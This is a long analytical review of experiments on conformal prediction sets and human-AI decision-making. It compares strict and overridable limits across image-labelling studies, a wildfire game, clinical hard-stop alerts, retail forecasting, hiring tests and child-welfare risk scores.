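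The accuracy curves therefore support the conclusion better than the explanation does, because they include every effect of the "Other" option, whether through overrides or through how carefully people study the list. The counts make it likely that harmful overrides were the main cause.

### What the task left out

The paper's opening diagram shows a human expert choosing between two lung conditions suggested by a system, pneumothorax and emphysema, but the participants in the experiment were online recruits who labelled noisy pictures of clocks and trucks. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge this and call for studies with domain experts such as doctors, though they warn that these would cost far more.

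Expertise probably matters less here than information. Participants in this study saw the same noisy image as the classifier and nothing else, so they had unusually little to contribute under lenient enforcement. In most real uses, as De Toni and colleagues point out, the expert may have information that the classifier lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to know when the set omits the right diagnosis, and her overrides would then be right more often than the participants' were.

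Doctors might also override good sets more often, because they trust their own judgement more than Prolific workers trust theirs when labelling pictures. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

The choice of noise level matters too. At 110, the classifier was much more accurate than people, so a rule that keeps people close to its suggestions could prevent many mistakes. On clearer images, where people make fewer mistakes, restriction would probably help less. The researchers could have repeated the test at the collection's three other noise levels, but each would have needed a new set of answers.

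VGG-19 was already an old design when the study ran, and classifiers have improved a lot since. With a stronger classifier, lenient users might override good prediction sets less often if they noticed how reliable the sets were. But people who label 71 images in 15 minutes have little chance to notice this, particularly if no one tells them which answers were right.

The researchers measured only whether the answers were correct, so the study has no evidence on how strict enforcement affects people's satisfaction, confidence or sense of making their own decisions. Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of cases. If the sets for one group omit the true answer more often, strict enforcement guarantees more mistakes in that group. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recommend that future work take fairness into account wherever the decisions affect people.

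### How later papers use the result

The claims grew stronger between versions of the paper, although the numbers of participants and answers stayed the same. In the first version, from 2023, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez wrote that systems that limit people's choices "may offer greater performance". In the abstract of the final version, which they presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, they dropped the "may" and wrote that limiting experts' agency leads to greater performance. They became more careful about counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption behind their algorithm. In the first version they described the study as verifying it, but in the final one they acknowledged that no experiment can.

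De Toni and colleagues' method for building better prediction sets assumes that people choose their answer from the set. They justify this assumption by citing the experiment, in which people who could answer from outside the set did worse. Their own tests used simulated people who could only choose from the set, so those tests add no evidence on how the strict and lenient rules compare.

The 2024 paper on counterfactual harm by Straitouri and colleagues estimates how accurate people are with sets of different sizes, using both the human answers in ImageNet16H-PS and a statistical model of choice. The dataset has human answers only for noise level 110, so the estimates for the two lower levels the paper covers, 80 and 95, have to come from the model.

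Gomez Rodriguez is an author of both these papers and of the original experiment, so their reliance on the result is not independent confirmation.

Giacchetta and colleagues, a mostly different group that includes De Toni, reanalysed the lenient answers in September 2026. They compared these answers with labels that other people had given without help in the original study by Steyvers and colleagues. On their test images, people were right about 77% of the time without sets and about 85% with them. The two groups of people seem similar enough to compare, since the 77% is close to the 76.0% that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez measured among their own participants.

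They also trained a model to predict which images a set would help with. Accuracy reached about 86% when the model could show sets for up to 90% of the images, compared with 85% when sets were always shown. Sets may therefore make lenient users less accurate on a few images, but not showing them for those images gains only about one percentage point.

The same paper includes a new experiment on the same image collection, in which each participant labelled 20 images. Participants could see prediction sets, at an alpha of 0.05, for at most 6 images in one condition and 14 in the other. Those allowed up to 14 were right 83% of the time, against 74% for those allowed up to 6. Some participants chose when to see a set, while the trained model decided for others. The second group was slightly more accurate, at 80% against 77%.

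Everyone in the new experiment could answer from outside the set, so it does not repeat the comparison between strict and lenient enforcement. In the closest analysis, Giacchetta and colleagues took the group for whom the model decided and replaced their answers with the classifier's prediction wherever a set had appeared. Accuracy rose from 80% to 82%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). This amounts to enforcing one label instead of a list, so it does not estimate how people would have done if they could choose only from the set.

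As of late 2026, no one appears to have run a full replication with new participants and both rules. It would be cheap by the standards of the field, because the images, lists and code are public and the original study cost £7,150. Random assignment and a published count for each group would remove the largest doubt about the original result. Including images on which people know something the classifier doesn't would test whether the finding extends beyond noisy photographs.

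## How often people leave the set when they may

The break-even condition depends on how often people override sets that contain the true answer, how often they override sets that lack it, and how often the second kind of override is right. The results of the experiment with 2,751 people include counts of harmful and helpful overrides in the lenient group, but not the number of answers they came from. Three other studies let people choose any label. None reports all three rates, but their figures allow some estimates.

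### What to measure

Adherence is the share of answers that lie inside the prediction set. If researchers report it separately for sets that contain the true answer and sets that lack it, readers can calculate the override rate for each. The share of overrides that are correct can't be calculated from adherence, so researchers need to report it as well.

Overall adherence cannot show whether overrides help. Suppose people give 1,000 answers at 94% coverage, so 940 sets contain the true answer (good sets) and 60 do not (bad sets). People leave the set 50 times, so adherence is 95%. Suppose those who leave a bad set are right 60% of the time, and 90% of those who leave a good set would have been right if they had stayed. The effect of the 50 overrides then depends on how many leave good sets and how many leave bad ones.

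| Where the 50 overrides fall | Good sets overridden | Bad sets overridden | Right answers compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on bad sets | 0 | 50 | 30 more |
| On good and bad sets alike | 47 | 3 | about 40 fewer |
| Only on good sets | 50 | 0 | 45 fewer |

The more often people stay inside the set, the less the choice of rule can matter. With 50 overrides in 1,000 answers, the two rules can differ by at most five percentage points, as long as people who stay inside the set would pick the same label under either rule.

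Adherence is also a poor measure of influence, because someone who would have answered "bear" anyway counts as adhering whenever the set includes "bear". Campagner (2026) examined this problem for AI advice in general, using four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81% of the time, but how much the advice influenced them and whether they relied on it appropriately varied.

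### How often answers fall inside the set

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people through Prolific for their main experiment and paid a bonus for correct answers. The tasks required fluent English but no special training. In one, people saw a photograph of a household object, taken from an odd angle, for 0.22 seconds and named the object. In another, they chose the emotion in a Reddit comment. In the third, they classified a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as an athlete or a political party.

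The researchers randomly assigned each person to one task and one kind of help: none, the classifier's top three labels, or a conformal set with about the same coverage. Each of the nine groups had 50 people. After 20 practice questions, participants answered 100 questions in the object task or 50 in either of the other two, and saw the correct answer after each question.

The table gives the accuracy gains as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people.

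| Task | Gain from sets over no help | Gain from sets over top three | Coverage of sets | Answers inside the set | Answers inside the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 94.1% | 95% | 97% |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 91.8% | 92% | 94% |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 | 98.2% | 99% | 99% |

All six gains were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, against 55.4% with the top three labels. In the object task, the top three labels alone were not significantly better than no help.

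Adherence to the conformal sets was very close to their coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people may be better able to judge when to trust sets of varying length. This is possible, but similar rates don't show that people left the right sets. In the emotion task, for example, about 200 of the 2,500 answers lay outside the set, and about 205 sets lacked the true answer. This could happen even if most of the 200 overrides were of sets that contained the true answer. The researchers did not publish how many overrides were of sets that lacked it, although they could have calculated this from the answers they already had.

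The screen also told participants the coverage, in words such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", and people may have left the set about as often as that number suggested. In a repeat of the object task with a weaker classifier, coverage and adherence both fell to about 80%. Since the stated and actual coverage changed together, the repeat doesn't show whether people were responding to the number on the screen or to worse sets.

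Much of the adherence is probably coincidence. In the object task, people without help were right more than 83% of the time, and only about 6% of the sets lacked the true answer. So at least 77% of the answers people gave on their own would have been inside the conformal set anyway.

The emotion task also shows that overrides can matter little when people struggle to choose within the set. About 41% of the answers were wrong. Even if every override was wrong and everyone shown a set without the right emotion had stayed in it, about a quarter of all answers would still have been wrong picks from sets that contained the right emotion.

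People chose labels outside the display more often in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, by Dongping Zhang and three co-authors. The study used 1,000 possible labels and had valid data from 599 Prolific users in the United States, about 150 in each of four groups. One group had no AI help. The others saw the classifier's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%.

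Each participant labelled 16 images and earned 25 cents for every right answer. Four were ordinary photographs like those the classifier had learned from. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other twelve, which made them unfamiliar to the classifier. Accuracy across all images was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a set.

The researchers report adherence per person, not per answer. Among people who saw conformal sets, 90% took all four of their answers on ordinary images from the set, and 48% did so for all twelve unfamiliar images. The second figure is much lower partly because people had three times as many chances to leave the set. Since 10% of people left at least once in four answers and 52% at least once in twelve, at least 2.5% of answers on ordinary images and at least 4.3% on unfamiliar ones came from outside the set. The true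 rates are higher if some people left more than once.

When people saw one suggested label per image, 39% accepted the label for all four ordinary images, and 3% did so for all twelve unfamiliar ones. These low rates are unsurprising because a single label is right less often than a list and is easier to reject.

### Leaving a set that contains the answer

Harmful overrides are easiest to measure in the single-label group. For the 20 unfamiliar images that the researchers classed as easy, the classifier's top label was always right, so every wrong answer was a rejection of a correct suggestion. The researchers estimate the group's accuracy on them at 89.6%, so it made harmful overrides about 10% of the time. Under strict enforcement, this group would have made no mistakes on these images.

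People who saw conformal sets for the same images did worse, at 79.5% accuracy, although every set contained the true label. The published figures do not show how many of their errors came from choosing a label outside the set and how many came from choosing a wrong label inside it.

For ordinary images, Zhang and colleagues report that 60% of the conformal group's wrong answers came when the set contained the correct label. This figure is probably too low. People answered wrongly 27% of the time on the 40 ordinary images, but only two of those images (5%) had a set without the correct label, so at least 80% of the errors should have come when the set contained it.

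In a second experiment, Babbar and colleagues recruited 60 people on Prolific, divided them into two groups and asked each person to label 15 small images, choosing from up to 100 categories. For 12 of the images, both groups saw sets that contained the true label, but one group's sets were shorter.

The group with the longer sets chose the true label in 81% of cases and a wrong label from the set in 19%, which leaves almost no overrides. The group with the shorter sets chose the true label in 88% of cases and a wrong label from the set in 6%. The remaining 6% must have been harmful overrides. Shorter sets improved accuracy overall but may have led more people to leave a good set. The size of this difference is uncertain, because each group gave about 360 answers and each figure has a margin of error of several points.

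### Staying in a set that lacks it

Babbar and colleagues chose the other three images to test the opposite mistake. For each one, the ordinary conformal set contained only wrong labels. One was a photograph of a forest, for which the set was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. People who saw these sets chose one of the wrong labels 93% of the time.

That leaves about six overrides among 90 answers, and the group's reported accuracy implies that nearly all of these overrides were right. The second group saw a message that the classifier was very unsure and would leave the decision to them. Their overall accuracy implies that about 28% of their answers on these three images were correct, so many people in the first group would probably have found the answer without seeing a set. The researchers picked these images for their misleading suggestions, so the images cannot give a typical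 rate, but people left even these sets only 7% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues had a larger number of difficult cases, although only four of their 80 images had conformal sets that lacked the true label. The single labels and lists of ten were wrong far more often on the hard, unfamiliar images. The researchers sorted these images into two groups by the length of their conformal sets, which averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other.

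| Help on the screen | Shorter-set images: right label shown | Shorter-set images: accuracy | Longer-set images: right label shown | Longer-set images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten labels | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

In the shorter-set group, the top label was never right, so every right answer people gave after seeing it was a helpful override. Strict enforcement would have reduced their accuracy from 17% to zero. People without help did better, at 24%, which suggests that some people accepted a wrong label they would otherwise have avoided, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

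The list of ten lowered accuracy more on the longer-set images. It contained the right label for only 20% of them, and people shown it reached 30% accuracy, so they must have correctly chosen a label outside the list for at least 10% of the images. But people without help reached 52%. People were apparently less likely to search beyond ten wrong labels than beyond one, perhaps because a list of ten seemed more likely to include the answer.

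The conformal sets avoided this by being very long. They contained the right label for 90% of the hard images, but on the images with the longest sets, people with sets did no better than people without help. Coverage would also have been lower for most blurred images. Across the full collection from which the researchers drew their images, it ranged from 72% to 91% under the five kinds of damage.

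### Trust and the strategies people described

Babbar and colleagues' first experiment compared conformal sets with single suggestions, using two groups of 15 participants. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the group given sets reported more trust in the classifier (8.00 out of 10, against 5.87) and rated the sets more useful (6.94 against 5.43). Both differences were statistically significant.

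The equal accuracy is weak evidence that sets do not help, because groups of 15 are too small to detect modest differences. The researchers also chose only images whose sets contained the true label, so anyone who left the set chose a wrong label. People may have trusted the sets more because they never saw one fail, although nobody told them the right answers. The paper does not report how often people in this experiment left the set.

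Zhang and colleagues measured perceived value by asking participants how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to keep the same kind of help for another 16 images. The averages were $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.70 for one label. Participants did not value sets more than the other two kinds of help, even though sets had added the most to their earnings, about 98 cents compared with 86 to 88 cents.

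The same participants could also describe how they approached the task. Of the 150 who saw sets, 39% said they looked at the predictions first and judged whether they fit the image. Another 23% said they formed an idea first and checked it against the set, and 10% said they consulted the set only when they could not recognise the image. Only about 1% said they relied entirely on their own judgement.

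Among people given a single suggestion, 17% said they began with the prediction and 23% with their own idea. In that group, 60% mentioned searching the tree of categories for a better label, compared with fewer than 30% in each of the other groups. These figures come from answers to an optional question at the end of the study, which two researchers sorted into types, so they are only a rough guide to what people did.

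Of the 26 people in the set group who said they trusted the predictions, half focused on the first few labels. Zhang and colleagues had listed the labels in order of the classifier's confidence, which told people more than which labels were in the set. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the order. Studies using these two designs may therefore be measuring different kinds of help, even if both are described as showing a conformal set.

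### What is known about trained users

No published study appears to report how often clinicians override prediction sets, split by whether the set contained the right answer. The closest evidence comes from *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), in which 62 cardiologists read heart tracings with simulated AI advice. One group received a single diagnosis and the other a set. The sets improved accuracy, especially on complex cases (effect size 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (0.67). The abstract gives no override rate, so the gain could have come from cardiologists choosing well within the sets or from knowing when to leave them.

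A preliminary study, *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), involved a physician and two AI models acting as doctors. A conformal method first marked each finding as present or absent, and all three could review only the findings marked present. This is closer to strict enforcement, so the study cannot show whether the physician would have wanted to restore any findings marked absent.

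Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found from hospital records that radiologists at first rejected 30% of an AI system's positive findings of blood clots in the lung, and 12% by the second year. These rates do not carry over to sets of several diagnoses, because a single yes-or-no flag leaves only one alternative.

Trained users may distrust sets for reasons that online participants lack. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. A specialist who sees an implausible diagnosis in a set might doubt the others and choose one outside it, even when the set contains the true class. The study did not test this, since no one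 used the sets to make decisions.

### Why the same set leads people to different answers

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Jessica Hullman and four co-authors describe strategies a person might use with a set. People using some of these strategies would almost never override the set, which could explain why people stay in bad sets.

One strategy is to start with a view and revise it using the set. Suppose someone thinks a blurred animal has a 1/2 chance of being an elephant, 1/3 of being a bear and 1/6 of being a dog. She then sees a set containing only bear and dog, with 95% coverage. In the simplest version of this strategy, described by Hullman and colleagues, she gives the labels in the set a total probability of 95%, divided in proportion to her earlier beliefs, and the labels outside it 5%. Bear rises to 63%, dog rises to 32% and elephant falls to 5%, so she answers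 "bear".

Someone who follows this rule will hardly ever leave a short set. The labels outside share 5% of the probability, while the best label inside must have at least 95% divided by the length of the set. An outside label can be the most probable only if the set has at least 20 labels. At 80% coverage, the set needs at least five.

The rule is mistaken because it ignores how sure she originally was. Even if she had been 99% sure the animal was an elephant, the rule would lower her confidence to 5%. If sets omit the true label for 5% of images like this one, "elephant" would be missing 5% of the time when the animal is an elephant, and at most 100% of the time when it is something else. Combining these chances with her original 99% leaves her at least 83% sure it is an elephant, so she should override the set.

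But coverage is an average over all images, and a classifier may rarely miss an elephant that is obvious to a person. If its sets omit the true label for only 1% of such images, a person who sees an elephant might be no more than about 50% sure of it after seeing a set without that label. Whether she should choose a label outside the set depends on coverage for images like the one in front of her, which the screen does not show.

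Other people use the set to limit what they consider. At the extreme, they treat every listed label as equally likely and everything else as impossible, like the random guesser in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, so they never choose a label outside the set, however bad the set is. A milder version is reasonable when searching takes effort. With 1,000 possible labels, checking them all may take more time than a 25-cent bonus is worth, so a person may accept a plausible label from the set even if she suspects there is a better one.

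A cautious person may instead choose the option with the least harmful worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions remotely. If the set contains melanoma and psoriasis, she may refer the patient urgently even though she thinks psoriasis is more likely. Their paper describes a result by Kiyani and colleagues that this strategy is the best way to guard against bad outcomes for someone who knows only the set and its coverage. The doctor's choice is inside the set but isn't her best guess, so adherence and accuracy are both poor measures of how well she used the set.

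People can also use a set to find a label it doesn't contain. Someone who sees "willow tree" in the set for a forest photograph may think of "forest". This would count as a helpful override, although the set prompted it. Zhang and colleagues found some signs of this with their hard, unfamiliar images. Wrong answers were on average 3.4 steps from the true label in a hierarchy of categories when the sets were longer, and 4.2 steps when they were shorter. The difference was small and may have other causes.

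Clinicians may not use the set to choose a label. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described checking whether a set excluded a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, or included one that meant a patient should stay in hospital. Adherence has no clear meaning for these uses, because the clinician is deciding on a treatment and may never name a diagnosis.

This variety is possible because a set doesn't show how likely each of its labels is. A person with accurate probabilities for every label and no other information can work out which choice has the best expected result. If the person has a set instead, Hullman and colleagues cannot name a single best procedure, even when the person has no other information. Someone who knew exactly how images relate to labels would not need a set, so sets can help only people whose knowledge is incomplete, and the best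 way to use a set depends on what they know.

None of the three studies with online participants gave people information that the classifier lacked, so they cannot show how such information changes how people use a set. In the object task, people had less information than the classifier because each photograph disappeared after 0.22 seconds.

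## Enforced and overridable limits in other tasks and in professional work

The experiments on prediction sets mostly test one choice at a time, made by people who have no information beyond what the classifier has. Other studies cover decisions that affect later ones, and work in which trained staff may have information that the software lacks.

### The wildfire game

In the game that Straitouri and colleagues published in October 2025, players try to stop a fire from spreading through a forest of 100 tiles. A healthy tile shows between one and nine trees. Each turn, every burning tile next to it has a 10% chance of setting it alight if it has one tree, 20% if it has two, and so on up to 90%. A fire burns out by itself after three turns. Each turn, the player chooses one burning tile to put out. The extinguished tile becomes burnt ground that can't catch fire again. The game ends when nothing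 is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games rates each burning tile as a target. The system rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player can treat any tile whose rating is within a margin, called epsilon, of the best. The screen fades the other tiles, and she cannot select them. If five burning tiles are rated 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0, she can choose between the top two with an epsilon of 0.1, among the top three with 0.2, among the top four with 0.5, and among all five with 1, which is the same as playing without help.

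The game has no true answer for the restricted list to include, as a prediction set might. A player who cannot treat the best tile may lose little or nothing if another is almost as good, or lose a lot if the fire spreads from that tile on later turns.

The researchers recruited 1,600 people through Prolific. Players needed no firefighting experience and completed only a short tutorial and a comprehension check. They earned £9 an hour, and the top-scoring 10% earned double. Each person played ten games at randomly assigned settings, for a total of 16,000 games, with 400 at each value of epsilon.

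People did best with an epsilon of about 0.1. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without help and 2.31% higher than that of the agent playing alone.

These percentages are easy to misread because the rewards are negative. A player loses one point for each tile that catches fire, or slightly less on later turns, so a 29.65% higher reward means about 30% fewer burned tiles. If people without help lost 40 tiles on average, people using the system would lose about 28.1 and the agent alone about 28.8. That would leave 60, 71.9 and 71.2 healthy tiles respectively, so the system's lead in healthy tiles would be 20% over unaided players and less than 1% over the agent. Whatever the starting figure, the agent alone achieves about 94% of the system's improvement over unaided people.

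The case for keeping a person in the game therefore rests on the 2.31% lead, which is probably somewhat too high. An epsilon of 0 almost reproduces the agent's play and an epsilon of 1 reproduces unaided play, so the best setting could hardly score below either. The researchers also chose the best setting and measured its lead on the same games, which favours settings that got lucky. They report a t-test with a p-value of 0.01, but an ordinary t-test doesn't correct for that choice.

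The study had no lenient group, in which players would see the faded tiles but could still choose them. It therefore supports restriction over no help, but doesn't compare strict with lenient enforcement. Adding such a group would have been simple, because the same screen would only have had to accept clicks on faded tiles, and the whole study cost £5,280. Lenient players might well have done worse than restricted ones, since they would have seen the same grid as the agent with far less practice. But players who beat the agent by choosing among its top-rated tiles may also have had some good ideas about the others.

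### Drug orders that the software blocks

Hospitals have compared enforced and overridable limits for years, although not with prediction sets. Doctors order drugs and tests through software that can interrupt them with an alert. They can dismiss a "soft stop", but a "hard stop" blocks the order until they take another step, usually phoning the pharmacy or the laboratory.

An alert rules out one action, whereas a prediction set rules out all but a few. Most alerts also apply a fixed rule, such as a ban on combining two drugs, so they have no adjustable coverage. But the basic trade-off is the same, since a block prevents mistakes when the rule is right for the patient and causes them when the patient is an exception.

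Clinicians tend to ignore most pop-up alerts, according to studies that Strom and Schinnar (2011) mention in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. Many alerts are of little practical importance, so ignoring them doesn't necessarily mean that doctors judge badly. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing with alerts.

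Strom and Schinnar also describe a randomised trial of a near-complete block at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident doctors, to two groups. For 985 of them, the software blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already on the other, unless the clinician phoned the pharmacist or entered that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other 986 continued with the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the combination.

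The block appeared 194 times, and in 57% of these cases the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. The same was true in only 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered the block. The block worked best in the first three months and became steadily less effective after that, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial early because four patients in the blocked group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. Two others missed warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused.

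Only 52 patients in that group had orders that triggered the alert, so about one in 13 of them had a delay or an omission. These cases resemble forced errors, except that the clinicians could have phoned to get past the block. They did not do so successfully or in time, so the phone option did not remove the risk of a wrong block.

The trial does not show whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers counted delays but not the bleeding that the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar say that counting it would have required a further review of patients' records. The trial also does not show how much better the block was than an on-screen alert that clinicians could dismiss, because it compared the block with a pharmacist's phone call. Before the trial, the ethics board had questioned whether the researchers could ethically withhold the block from half of the clinicians, but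 its view later changed completely.

### Blocking and dismissible alerts side by side

The Cleveland Clinic used hard-stop and soft-stop alerts when doctors ordered duplicate laboratory tests. Doctors had to phone the laboratory and justify the test to get past a hard stop, but they could override a soft stop without giving a reason. The hard stop prevented 92.3% of duplicate orders and the soft stop 42.6%.

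Gary Procop, one of the researchers, told Physician's Weekly that many doctors tried several times to get past the hard stop before realising that they couldn't. They evidently had not read the alert, which told them to phone. If doctors also dismiss soft stops without reading them, many of those overrides do not reflect a judgement about the patient.

During the study of the hard stop, doctors phoned to request 414 exceptions and the laboratory granted every one. The hard stop therefore filtered out orders only because doctors who did not care enough to call dropped them. Requiring some effort for an override probably removes careless overrides first, but the warfarin trial suggests that it also delays some necessary ones.

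A study of testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients, found no such advantage for blocking. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) explains that US hospitals must report every new positive test and can face financial penalties for high rates of infections that appear after admission. This gives hospitals a reason to prevent unnecessary tests, for example when a laxative may be causing the diarrhoea. ACP Gastroenterology (2022) summarised results from 15 hospitals that had each tried one of three methods.

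| Method | Hospitals | Tests ordered per 1,000 patient-days, before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 24% |
| Soft stop | 4 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 28% |
| Staff intervention without software | 2 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 21% |

Only four hospitals used soft stops, so small differences between the rows mean little, and the hospitals that used hard stops may have differed from the rest in other ways. The outcome also differs from the one in Cleveland, where researchers counted how many alerts led a doctor to drop the order. The count here covers all tests, including those that never set off an alert, so it also reflects doctors learning when not to order one.

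The two results are therefore compatible. A soft stop may be enough when the alert gives doctors a fact they had missed, such as the patient's recent laxative use, and they agree with the reason for the rule. A doctor who wants the duplicate test anyway learns little from an alert and can click past it.

A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues found mixed reactions to hard stops among staff. According to TechTarget, staff accepted the alerts well in two of the studies, in one probably because the alerts were rare. The reviewers called hard stops powerful but wanted hospitals to check carefully for harm and involve users in the design. Unlike a hard stop, a strict prediction set constrains every decision, not only the occasional dangerous one.

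These studies mostly counted how often doctors complied, which is the equivalent of adherence, and none measured accuracy as the image experiment did. Higher compliance is an improvement only when the rule is right.

### Merchants who overrule software

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) is close to a test of strict against lenient enforcement among professionals. A car parts retailer used software that recommended which products to remove from which stores. For each product, the company followed the recommendation in a randomly chosen minority of stores, while in the rest its merchants could override it and keep the product on sale.

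The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits on products in their growth stage but lowered them on mature and declining ones. A merchant who knows the market probably has more to add on a new product, which has little sales history for software to learn from, than on an old one, whose past sales already reflect most of what she knows.

Unlike most field studies, this experiment used random assignment, but the software recommended a single action, like a single-option set. The study therefore compares full automation with human discretion and does not show how merchants would do if the software gave them a short list.

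In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ran another large experiment at a spare parts chain and got the opposite result. The software forecast demand for each product and used the forecast to decide how much stock to hold. Profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the forecast than when the software worked alone.

One likely reason for the difference is that merchants in the 2020 experiment reversed a final decision, while here they corrected one input and the software still calculated the stock. The products also differed.

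The 24 merchants in the later experiment adjusted the forecasts for about 72% to 82% of products in the groups that Kesavan and colleagues report. This is very low adherence by the standards of prediction sets, but the adjustments still increased profits. Nearly all of the gain came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, where much less money was at stake, the adjustments reduced profits. Adjustments also helped much more with growing products, which made up only 3% of the range.

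The researchers' appendix includes a formula for when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let e be the software's error and a the merchant's adjustment. The new error is e + a, and its variance, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e, a)

The last term, the covariance, is negative when the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any constant bias, the adjustment reduces the error only if

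cov(e, a) < −½ × var(a)

In the experiment, var(a) was about 2,361 and cov(e, a) was about −2,065. The variance of the adjustments added about 2,361 to the total, and twice the covariance subtracted about 4,130, so the total variance fell by about 1,770.

This condition is the counterpart for forecasts of the break-even condition for prediction sets. A merchant can have real private information, with a covariance well below zero, and still make the forecast worse because her adjustments are too large or too scattered. With the same scatter but a covariance of −1,000, her adjustments would have raised the variance by 361. Private information justifies an override only if it improves the forecast by more than the accompanying noise worsens it.

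In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) examined six collections of forecasts from several industries and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy only about half the time. Downward adjustments did better than upward ones. Fildes and colleagues don't explain every case, but optimism about sales would produce this pattern, since it leads people to raise forecasts that were already high enough.

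### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the colour but could hire anyone, so enforcement was lenient. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

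Workers in these jobs leave quickly, with a median stay of 99 days, and firms spend weeks training them. The researchers therefore judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Among hired workers who had left by the end of the study, those the test rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. Introducing the test also lengthened the average stay.

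Hoffman and colleagues count it as an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant after passing over a green one, or a red applicant when a yellow or green one was available. Comparing similar pools of applicants, they found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Those managers should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. The study also found no sign that their hires were more productive, so the managers were probably not giving up long stays for better work.

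No managers in the study had to follow the test, so it does not measure what strict enforcement would have achieved. The researchers also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants turned her down looks in the data like one who overruled the test. A manager might also have made many exceptions because her green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for such differences as far as their data allowed.

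Even if the finding is right, it compares managers who make more exceptions with those who make fewer, so some individual exceptions may still have been good, as with the growth-stage products. The test also differs from a prediction set because its colours ranked applicants without excluding anyone, and the firms did not guarantee how often the best applicant would be green.

The managers had information that the test lacked, because they read résumés and interviewed people. In this job at least, that information seems to have misled them more often than it helped. Hoffman and colleagues take this as evidence of bias or mistaken beliefs.

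### Call workers who saw wrong scores

The best evidence that people can override the right cases comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-welfare call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The workers decide whether to investigate. If the model's score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

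This is a lenient rule, but overriding it takes extra effort. The closest equivalent would be a prediction set with "investigate" as its only option, but a score forecasts later events, not whether the worker should investigate. Workers also have to weigh things the model does not predict, such as recent investigations and the county's limited resources.

For some time after the launch, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero instead of the correct value. The wrong scores were usually close to the right ones. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) could recalculate the correct scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

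Workers responded to the scores but did not follow them automatically. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They investigated 66% of the cases that showed the mark, but only 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

Workers overrode 43% of the wrong marks and fewer than 34% of the right ones, so they could tell them apart only to some extent. Overriding a correct mark was not necessarily a mistake, because a correct score does not prove that an investigation is the best use of resources.

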